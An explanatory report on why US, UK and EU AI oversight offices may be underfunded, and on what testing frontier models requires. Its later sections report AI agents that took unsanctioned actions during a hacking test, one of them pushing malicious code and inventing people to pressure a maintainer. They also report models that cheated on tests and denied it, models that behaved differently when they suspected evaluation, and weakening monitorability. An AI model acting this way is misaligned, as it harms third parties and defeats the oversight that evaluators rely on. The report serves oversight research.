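# Unfunded mandates and hollow AI oversight offices in the US, UK and EU

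## When is an AI oversight office hollow?

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a public office to examine the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials have to find out what a private company's newest model can do, and whether it could do serious harm, while the company knows far more about the model than they do. A mandate is the set of duties that a law, order or ministerial decision gives to a public body. It can describe this job in a few lines, but doing the job takes engineers, computing power, money and some leverage over the companies. A hollow office exists in law or on an organisation chart but lacks the money, staff, expertise, access or authority it needs for its main task.

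A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and classes the most capable as carrying "systemic risk". An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

### The three offices

CAISI, the American office, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk. It signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their models for abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, and its official web page called it NIST's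 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI describes its purpose as testing leading models and informing governments about the risks so they can act.

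The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* and put it inside the directorate-general for digital policy. The Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the only authority with that job across the EU.

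### Two meanings of "unfunded mandate"

In American law, "unfunded mandate" has a narrow meaning that has little to do with AI oversight offices. From the 1970s onwards, groups such as the National League of Cities and the National Governors Association complained that Washington kept giving states and cities duties without the money to carry them out. Congress responded by passing the *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023) explains that the Act covers any provision that puts an enforceable duty on a state, local or tribal government or on the private sector. It also covers provisions that cut the federal aid authorised to help them meet an earlier duty. A mandate counts as unfunded unless the federal government fully covers its estimated cost.

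When a committee reports a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan cost estimator, must state whether the direct cost of the bill's mandates reaches a threshold in the first year they apply or any of the next four. Congress set the threshold at $50 million for mandates on other governments and $100 million for mandates on firms, both rising with inflation. By 2026 the thresholds were $107 million for governments, the figure in CBO's *H.R. 2571, Self-Insurance Protection Act* (2026), and $214 million for firms.

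A member of either chamber can then raise a point of order, a formal objection to considering the bill, on two grounds. The first is that the committee never published CBO's estimate, which applies to both kinds of mandate. The second is that the bill's duties on states, localities and tribes would cost more than the threshold; costs to companies are not grounds for this objection. Even if an objection is valid, the chamber can vote to consider the bill anyway. The Act also has wide exemptions, which usually include conditions attached to a federal grant and provisions necessary for national security. The national security exemption could cover a good deal of AI legislation.

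None of this applies to a federal office's own workload. CBO interprets a mandate as a requirement that a nonfederal entity do something or refrain from doing something. Congress could therefore order CAISI to test every frontier model, give it no money to do so, and still not impose an unfunded mandate in the statutory sense.

A 2026 bill on the theft of AI models shows how the 1995 Act treats private firms and federal agencies differently. The bill would require federal agencies to identify foreign entities that illicitly copy American models, and the Commerce Department to share what it learns with the models' owners. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) identifies a private-sector mandate, because American firms would have to watch for transactions with newly sanctioned parties and block their assets, but it puts the cost well under the threshold. The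 agencies' extra work would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and, with operating expenses, cost $35 million through 2031. CBO listed that sum separately, as spending "subject to the availability of appropriated funds". If Congress passed the bill but never appropriated the $35 million, the agencies would still have to do the work, and the 1995 Act would give nobody grounds to object.

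In its looser sense, "unfunded mandate" includes duties that an office lacks the means to carry out itself. One of Congress's stated concerns in the 1995 Act, which uses the narrow sense, was that unfunded duties would displace a local government's other essential work. Similarly, someone in an overloaded office has to choose which duties to drop, and outsiders may never learn which ones were dropped.

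### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress can easily give an agency duties without the money to carry them out, because it normally funds agencies in two steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes both. An authorisation law creates the agency or programme, gives it its duties, and may name a sum for each year. An appropriation law, which different committees write and Congress usually renews every year, lets the agency commit money. The sum in the authorisation is only guidance, and the appropriation can provide less or nothing.

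Congress can also provide money where no current authorisation exists. House rules forbid this, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* notes that the House Rules Committee typically waives the rule for final agreements between the chambers, and once the appropriation is law the agency may spend all of it. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 512 expired authorisations tied to $494 billion of funding for 2026. An authorisation therefore does not guarantee an office funding and is often not needed for it.

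CAISI has been operating without a basis in statute. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would provide one and authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Congress had already appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Even the larger authorisation would have given CAISI no money until Congress appropriated it.

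In Britain and the EU, an office's duties and funding can also come from separate decisions, though not through the same two steps as in the US. A minister or an EU regulation sets the duty, and a budget sets how much the office can spend on it.

### Legal power and capacity

Money is only part of the problem. An office can have legal powers that it lacks the practical capacity to use, or the capacity to do work that it has no legal power to do.

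The European Commission says the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions. The OECD gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. To use these powers, the Office needs people who can design a sound evaluation and defend the result against the company's engineers and lawyers. AISI relies instead on companies' cooperation. It reports having access to leading models before release and attributes this to close collaboration with the companies. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. Companies can stop sharing with either body, however good its testers are.

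A workable test of an oversight office has five parts:

1. Money: can the office pay for the task at the pace the task sets, and for longer than a year at a time? (CAISI's funds for 2026 included part of a loan, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.)
2. Staff: are enough people in post, as opposed to posts on a recruitment page, and do they work on the main task?
3. Technical expertise: can those people design and interpret a test that the developer's own engineers would take seriously?
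4. Access to models: does the office get the model early enough, and in a form that lets the test answer the question?
5. Authority that someone must heed: when the office reports a danger, does a company, a minister or a court have to respond?

Whether an office is hollow depends on its main task. An office that writes voluntary guidelines may not need access to unreleased models, but one charged with catching dangerous models before release is hollow without it, whatever else it has. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Hiring rules limit how quickly an office can turn money into staff, and doubling its budget does not oblige companies to hand over their models. The test yields a judgement rather than a score. Obernolte's difficulty in naming a figure suggests that this judgement is still rough, at least on money.

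A hypothetical case illustrates the importance of access. Suppose a country founds a Model Testing Bureau with $60 million a year, guaranteed for five years, and orders it to determine before release whether each new frontier model could help an amateur attack a power grid. The Bureau hires 90 people, most of them good security engineers. The law requires the energy minister to answer any warning within a week. The Bureau comfortably meets the criteria for money, staff, expertise and authority.

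But the law doesn't require companies to hand over their models. The companies voluntarily give the Bureau a customer account two days before launch. Its engineers can test the model only with its safeguards on, so they learn that it refuses dangerous requests made in the usual ways, but not what it would do for an attacker who had got round the safeguards. Two days is too short for the engineers to try very hard to do so themselves. The Bureau publishes a careful report on every model, and an auditor who checks its spending against its budget finds nothing wrong. Yet it has never answered the question in its mandate. Another $60 million would buy more reports of the same kind, while a clause requiring companies to provide the model a month earlier, with the safeguards off, would cost the treasury very little.

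### Four conditions that look alike

A thin or ineffective office often has a problem other than hollowness, and that problem needs a different remedy. Critics tend to call such offices hollow because they look that way from outside.

Any new office will fail the staff test in its first months, while it is still hiring. It is more useful to check whether posts are filling and whether staff will be in place when the office's duties fall due. Recruitment at the AI Office has been slow and difficult, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications took several months, staff had to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Uuk was worried about timing because the AI Act sets deadlines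 for the work. A slow start is much easier to excuse in an office that has two years to prepare than in one whose powers are already in force.

A small office can be adequate. If CBO is right that the threat-sharing and reporting in the model-theft bill would take five people, then a five-person team doing that work is not hollow. The same team would be hollow if it were ordered to test every frontier model.

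An office that has the staff and access to find and report problems, but is ignored, is harder to classify. Whether it is hollow depends again on its task. If its task is to inform ministers, and they read a clear warning and decide to do nothing, the office has done its job. The failure is theirs, and more staff would not fix it. If its task is to keep dangerous models off the market, and neither the company nor anybody in government has to act on its findings, it is hollow because it lacks the authority the task requires. The boundary between these cases is not sharp, because an advisory office whose advice never changes anything will struggle to keep the good people it needs.

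A hollow office lacks something its main task needs and has no realistic prospect of getting it in time. A hiring freeze will make a new office hollow, and a wider mandate on the same budget will do the same to a small office that was coping.

### Why headcounts mislead

The figure most often quoted about an oversight office is its total staff, which can leave out nearly everything in the test above. The AI Office is the clearest example. In a parliamentary reply in 2026, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen put its staff at more than 140. Just over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and most of those 40 had technical backgrounds.

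Many of the rest do other things. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units, which cover robotics, innovation, health and "societal good" as well as safety and regulation. The Office also promotes AI by managing an alliance that encourages its adoption and co-ordinating a network of "AI Factories". The staff total therefore includes people who fund research or help hospitals adopt AI, as well as those who test models. Counting only the safety unit, however, would understate the enforcement effort, because staff in the regulation and compliance unit also work on the Act.

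A headcount also doesn't show seniority: it falls by the same amount whether an office loses three directors or three new recruits. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials out of CAISI.

Comparisons between offices also go wrong when they count different kinds of staff. AISI currently lists more than 100 technical staff, and counts its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. That figure makes AISI look smaller than the AI Office, which has 140 staff, but it is more than twice the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

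## Why would a government create an office and then starve it?

A government can end up with a hollow office because somebody wanted one, or because several people made reasonable decisions separately and nobody checked how they fitted together. Political scientists and sociologists have proposed at least half a dozen explanations since 1960. Most of their evidence comes from schools, tax collection, pollution control and foreign aid, so it applies to AI offices only by analogy. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because more money helps an office that is short of staff by accident but does little for one that ministers never wanted to work.

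### Reassuring the public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the American political scientist Murray Edelman looked for the conditions under which the public goes quiet while governments regulate business. He used the word "quiescence" because silence is observable, whereas apathy is a state of mind. He developed the argument in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which is about how politics shapes what people want and fear.

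Edelman argues that a new law and a new agency reassure an unorganised public that somebody is dealing with a threat it worries about but can't assess for itself. The regulated industry is organised and knows what it stands to lose, so it tracks every ruling and concentrates on those that affect its profits. Politicians can later cut the agency's budget with few people noticing. Repealing the law would be riskier, because voters would see that their protection had gone.

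Edelman drew on existing accounts of American business regulation, which illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. Public calm is also weak evidence for the pattern, since people would be just as calm if the regulator worked well. Econlib's 2010 blog post *A Must Read* applied the idea to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, saying that she provided "symbolic reassurance". But the bureau went on to win billions of dollars for consumers.

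The theory can apply even when a minister sincerely believes that founding an office has dealt with the problem. Boussaguet and Faucher, who studied how European governments responded to Covid-19 and how France responded to the 2015 terrorist attacks, conclude that all politicians use symbols, whether consciously or not. If Edelman is right, the office should get its money in bursts after frightening news and lose it quietly once attention fades.

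### Looking the part

The sociology paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt departments and procedures because society regards them as proper. A company without a safety department looks negligent to insurers and courts, whether or not these departments prevent accidents. By the same reasoning, once people see a technology as dangerous, a government without an office for it looks negligent too.

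When the structure an organisation is expected to have doesn't suit its work, checking results closely would expose the mismatch. The organisation therefore lets its daily work diverge from that structure, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". It measures what is easy to defend, as when hospitals record patients treated rather than cured, and outsiders accept staff credentials as a substitute for results. Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that these organisations will try to minimise inspection and evaluation. They expect this mainly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and the output of a safety test on an AI model is hard for outsiders to judge.

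The paper is conceptual. It illustrates its propositions with schools, hospitals and firms, and suggests studies that could test them. Meyer and Rowan don't regard decoupling as fraud, because committed staff often improvise to get the real work done. They also expect these organisations to survive, with funders supporting them "almost automatically year after year". Their theory is therefore a poor explanation of why a government would starve an office, and a much better fit for the well-funded but ineffective Model Testing Bureau imagined in the previous section.

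Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) extended this line of thought to poor countries. *Looking Like a State* uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function. Their clearest case is Indian primary education. In 1996 researchers found 48% of teachers absent from rural government schools in the states they surveyed. India launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, teachers and training. Enrolment rose, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%. In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

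To show that such cases are part of a wider pattern, Pritchett and colleagues used three international ratings of how well governments function to calculate each country's average progress since independence. At that pace, the 15 weakest states would need 672 years to reach Singapore's level. This figure is only a rough illustration, because it relies on subjective ratings and assumes progress at a constant rate. The cases are better evidence, and they suggest that extra money can expand an institution's outward form without improving how it functions.

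The same paper describes a second way to fail, "premature load bearing", in which a young organisation is given tasks far beyond its capacity and breaks down before it can learn. This could happen to a new office anywhere. The mimicry argument is harder to apply to rich countries, because it depends partly on foreign donors who reward governments for adopting approved forms. Britain and the United States did give their AI institutes nearly identical names in 2023, but that doesn't show that either office was hollow.

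### Designed by its opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that agencies are weak because of the bargaining that produces them. Wikisum's *Moe*, a graduate-student summary of his 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", quotes one sentence as its main point: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." An agency's supporters usually need votes from its opponents to pass a law, and the opponents ask for a say in the agency's design. They can demand a divided structure, a slow procedure or a right of appeal at every step.

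Workplace safety is one of Moe's cases. Unions wanted the Labor Department to control the whole system. The law Congress passed in 1970 let the department write and enforce the rules, but put research in another department and appeals before an independent commission. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they gave employers several places to resist.

An agency's supporters can also weaken it. They know they may lose the next election, so they tie the agency down with detailed rules that their successors can't easily change, and the agency then struggles to adapt. Presidents take part in the bargaining too, and Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that a president has a large say over which agencies exist, and in what form, before making any appointment or proposing any budget.

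Moe's account fits offices that come out of negotiated legislation, such as the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers come from the AI Act. It fits CAISI less well because Congress had not written that office into law, so opponents had no founding bill to weaken. They could still press for a small appropriation.

Snowberg and Ting (2022) examine what happens when opponents of an agency win power in *An Organizational Theory of State Capacity*. They model the state as a series of layers. The first layer handles easy problems, and harder ones pass upwards to people with more expertise. Whoever holds power can idle any layer for the next period. In the model, politicians idle the layers that handle the hardest problems first because those cost the most to run.

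Snowberg and Ting's real-world example is the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Between 2010 and 2017 it lost about a quarter of its enforcement staff and 15% of its budget after inflation, and the share of individual taxpayers it audited fell from 0.9% to 0.5%. Audits of high earners fell partly because the specialist units were short of resources, while very poor families who could claim a tax credit faced higher audit rates. They attribute the shift to the Republican-controlled Congress. Their model assumes politicians can restart an idle layer at no cost, which is optimistic for any office that relies on scarce engineers, who will have found other jobs.

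### More duties, the same staff

A government can also hollow out an office while passing laws that it sincerely wants enforced. In *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2026) studied agencies in six European countries, where legislatures add policies more often than they repeal them and staff numbers don't keep up. Officials respond with "policy triage", choosing which tasks to do properly and which to postpone or neglect. No single law causes the shortage, so each new law's sponsor can truthfully say that it adds only a little work.

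How badly an agency suffers depends partly on whether politicians face consequences for overloading it. According to Knill and colleagues' chapter on Italy, politicians there can shift the blame for poor implementation with almost no consequences for themselves, and agencies have few ways to obtain more resources. Austerity and rigid central control of personnel made the overload worse. The chapter on the United Kingdom describes frequent and severe triage at England's Environment Agency. Good administration protects agencies only partly. The chapter on Denmark found that local environmental authorities postponed tasks even though the country had added relatively few policies.

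Case studies like these can't easily separate the effect of new duties from everything else that happens to an agency. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025) look for causal evidence in *Administrative overload and policy triage*, which examines the introduction of the US Acid Rain Program, a federal scheme to cut emissions from power stations. They are concerned that a new policy without new staff can make government less effective overall, because officials make room for it by neglecting older work.

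This research concerns established agencies with decades of accumulated rules, so it applies most directly to existing regulators that receive AI duties on top of their other work. A new AI office has no such backlog, but it can acquire one quickly if every new AI law requires it to write another report.

### Why a weak office may stay weak

Politicians who can see that an office is weak, and would like its policy to work, may still leave it as it is. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) sets out reasons for this, using a model in which a law specifies a range of permitted outcomes. An official chooses an outcome to aim for but misses by a random amount, which tends to be smaller when capacity is higher. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the official may be caught and punished.

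In an invented example, a law caps imports of a product at 100 tonnes a month, and the official in charge would privately prefer more. In a competent agency, imports are never more than 10 tonnes off the official's target. Aiming for 100 tonnes breaks the law half the time, but aiming for 90 removes the risk completely. In an incompetent agency, imports can be up to 100 tonnes off target. Aiming for 100 still breaks the law half the time, and aiming for 90 breaks it about 40% of the time. Because giving up 10 tonnes reduces the risk so little in the incompetent agency, the official there has more reason to ignore the law and aim for the amount they prefer.

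Weak capacity therefore hurts politicians both because the agency makes more mistakes and because its officials try less hard to comply. A companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, shows that both effects make new laws less worth passing.

The 2004 paper concludes that politicians in this position have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts. The import example suggests why. Tougher penalties achieve less when officials break the law by accident. If training cut the largest error from 100 tonnes to 90, the second official's risk when aiming for 90 would fall by about one percentage point. Only a big improvement changes behaviour much, and the politician who pays for it may have left office before it arrives. The companion chapter argues that politicians should always prefer capable officials, even ones who support the other party. This is compatible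 with the trap, because a politician can want a capable agency and still gain too little from the first improvement to pay for it.

This is a mathematical argument rather than a finding about particular governments. For an AI office, it would mean that a minister sees little point in giving legal powers to testers whose results are unreliable, and then little point in funding testers who have no powers. Sisak and Swank model a similar trap based on trust, in which officials put little effort into proposals they expect politicians to reject, and politicians reject them because officials have put in little effort.

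Some leaders bypass weak agencies instead. *Bureaucratic Circumvention* (Polga-Hecimovich, 2013) analysed delegation decisions from more than 35,000 presidential decrees in Latin America. Presidents were more likely to turn to a new agency, the army or a contractor when the existing agency was weak and when the policy mattered more to them. A new office can therefore be a sign that a leader is serious, but its founding is weak evidence of intent either way.

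### When nobody meant to starve it

An office can also end up underfunded through ordinary administration, without any of these motives. Governments often set budgets before they know what the duties will be. The EU adopted its long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 in December 2020, and the Commission proposed the AI Act four months later. Money for a duty added mid-period usually has to come from another programme, whose defenders will object. The first estimate may also be little better than a guess. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed, which was a practical difficulty as well as a political one.

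Hiring takes time even when an office has the money. Managers have to define a post, advertise it, interview candidates and often wait for security checks. A new technical team can't hire everybody at once because it needs its first recruits to judge the next ones. Meanwhile, unspent salary money builds up, and a budget official may reasonably conclude that the office asked for too much.

The American government also has high turnover at the top. Knight Foundation's *Comprehensive Public Sector Reform* puts it at about 4,000 senior officials after a change of administration, of whom 1,700 need Senate approval. In a typical European parliamentary system, only the ministers, a few deputies and a small personal staff leave. An American office can therefore spend months under an acting head who is reluctant to start anything large.

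Pay caps cause a shortage of expertise rather than money. Governments limit salaries to control costs and prevent favouritism. This does little harm for most jobs, but a lot when the office needs the same engineers as the companies it examines. A larger budget lets the office hire more people at the capped salary, but may still not attract the few who can design a difficult test. The cap is only partly an innocent explanation, since a government can usually grant exceptions. If ministers have refused one after hearing how the cap affects hiring, they have chosen to leave the office short of expertise.

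### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations are compatible with a thin office in its first year. They diverge afterwards, and four things are worth watching.

Budgets are the easiest evidence to follow. If the money was simply late, the budget should catch up within a year or two. A budget that jumps after a scare and then sinks fits Edelman's account better, and one that falls after a change of government, with the most expert teams going first, fits Snowberg and Ting's. The budget has to be compared with the office's duties as well as its past budgets, because under the overload account spending can rise every year and still fall behind. It also has to be compared with the budgets of other offices in the same department, since a 10% cut is weak evidence about this office if all of them lost 10%.

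A government's response to a reported shortage is more revealing, because ministers can't claim ignorance once the head of an office or an auditor has told them exactly what is missing. A government that didn't intend the shortage should then fix it or give a date for fixing it. If Moe is right, the office's supporters will fight for the money and lose where its opponents hold a veto. If Pritchett and colleagues are right, the government will reply with a new strategy or a reorganisation. In an overloaded system, officials may express sympathy but do nothing, especially where the people who pass the laws don't have to pay for the staff.

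The total number of vacancies doesn't show why posts are empty. Funded posts that managers keep advertising but applicants reject over the salary suggest that the pay cap is the cause, while funded posts that ministers have frozen do not. An office that quickly fills its communications and policy jobs but not its engineering jobs looks more like Meyer and Rowan's decoupled organisation.

Suppressed findings are the hardest to explain innocently. Slow hiring may leave an office with nothing to report, but it doesn't explain why anyone would suppress a report that exists. A government that founded an office to calm people has a motive to hide an alarming result, because it would undo the reassurance that Edelman describes. In Meyer and Rowan's account, there may be nothing to hide because the organisation avoided collecting the awkward data. Testers of dangerous capabilities have good reasons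 for secrecy, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody build one, but a government can usually disclose that a model failed a test without disclosing how.

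## What does an office need to test a frontier model?

A government evaluation of a frontier model takes about ten steps, from agreeing on access to retesting after an update. An office that lacks the means for one of these steps can still publish a report, but it must rely on the developer's word for part of the answer.

### Getting hold of the model

The office first has to agree with the developer on which version of the model it will get, for how long and with what restrictions. For this it needs lawyers, and engineers who know what to ask for. It also needs the developer's goodwill, unless a law compels the developer to provide access.

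Restrictive access terms can prevent proper testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap stops them from running large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

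The office should also ask for a copy of the model with its safety filters off, the model's full written reasoning and, for some tests, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer may refuse for commercial or security reasons. If it does, the office has to accept the developer's account of what the model can do without its filters.

### A safe place to run it

Many tests can run on the developer's servers, but if a test needs the weights, the office has to host the model itself and protect it from theft. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo proposing an enlarged CAISI, estimates that this would take 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Security would be harder to provide than computing, because the memo calls for a site with no outside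 network connection that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. FAS warns that hosting a model without such a site would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. The centre would instead have to work on the developer's servers and trust that the model it was testing was the one the company would release.

The office also has to stop the model from doing harm during the test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve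 it.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test live. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while several teams, helped by the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Reaching that point took about two months, even though AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

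Investigating such an incident can also take a lot of work. Anthropic found that tests built by an outside partner had mistakenly connected its models to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. A second search, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covered roughly 481 million. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

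### Choosing the risks and building the tests

No office can test for every risk, and choosing which ones to test for takes people who understand both the models and the threats. For weapons, it may also take security clearances and secret data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that already have the expertise, such as Energy or Homeland Security. An office without such partners may end up testing only for the risks the developer has chosen to study.

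Somebody then has to build the tests. A small office can borrow software, since AISI made parts of its evaluation software public in June 2026. Borrowing the questions is riskier because a published test can end up in a model's training data. Hard new questions are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber test would need "zero-days", software flaws that nobody has made public. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that rate, buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running it.

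An office that can't build its own tests can rerun the developer's. This may catch a false score, but it won't show whether the tests measure the right thing.

### Finding what the model can do, and what its safeguards stop

A model's score depends heavily on the tools and software that testers put around it. Drawing out its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes engineers to try many set-ups and enough computing power to repeat each one. When AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). If that reflects its true success rate, an office that could run only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Ten attempts would cut the chance of missing the ability to about 3%. An office that can't do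 this work has to trust that the developer looked hard for such abilities, even though finding them might delay its product.

Safeguard testing measures how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the model that customers use. The office needs people skilled at getting around filters, and it needs the developer's permission to try, since the ordinary terms of use may forbid it. Testers learn most by running the same requests with the filters on and off. They mostly see refusals if they have only a customer account. An unfiltered copy alone lets them learn what the model can do, but they have to take the developer's word that the filters will work.

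### Comparing the model with people

A minister can learn little from a score of 22 steps out of 32 without a human comparison, such as AISI's estimate that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. To get a firmer comparison, an office has to recruit professionals, pay them to attempt the same task and time them.

For weapons, it is often useful to compare amateurs who have the model's help with amateurs who have only a search engine. Such a study needs volunteers, ethical approval and a harmless stand-in for the real task, and the result may still be unclear. FAS notes that evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, and that this uncertainty was enough to trigger extra safeguards. An office with no measure of how people perform without the model has to rely on the developer's judgement of whether an ability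 is dangerous.

### Reading the results

An office needs experts to read what the model did, as well as count its correct answers. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Evaluators also have to look for cheating. In one analysis of cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models didn't do so more often. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in that study wouldn't admit to cheating, so evaluators can't rely on asking the model.

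Evaluators read a model's written reasoning to work out why it acted as it did, but this is also becoming less reliable. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), states that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

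### When the model suspects a test

AISI's December article also describes a problem with the tests themselves. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently because of it. But testers are left with hardly any runs in which the model didn't consider this. If it behaves well, they can't tell whether it would do so everywhere or only when it expects to be tested. This is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time, although a failure might mean that it held back.

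Evidence is mixed on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick, "very tentative" experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

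*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. Testers therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that every model behaves better in tests and marking all the results down.

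Even bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. AISI's researchers reconstructed the July incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed that nothing was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested.

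To study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an office needs researchers who can disguise a test, vary the clues in it and compare the results. Some of the work also requires access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic used such access to examine Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offered little estimate of how the behaviour changed. An office can't make that estimate without its own access to the model's internal activity.

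### Reporting and retesting

A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The office needs writers who can explain a technical result to a minister, a secure way to pass on dangerous details, and permission to publish the rest. If the access agreement lets the company block publication, the public has to rely on the company's summary. IFP budgets $10.2 million a year for sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

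A result also applies only to the version tested. The developer may retrain the model, change its filters or give it new tools. Peralice's two versions of Fable show how much behaviour can shift with a minor update. The office therefore needs notice of changes, continued access and a set of tests it can rerun quickly. Otherwise it has to trust that the released model is close enough to the one it examined.

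### Why the job keeps growing

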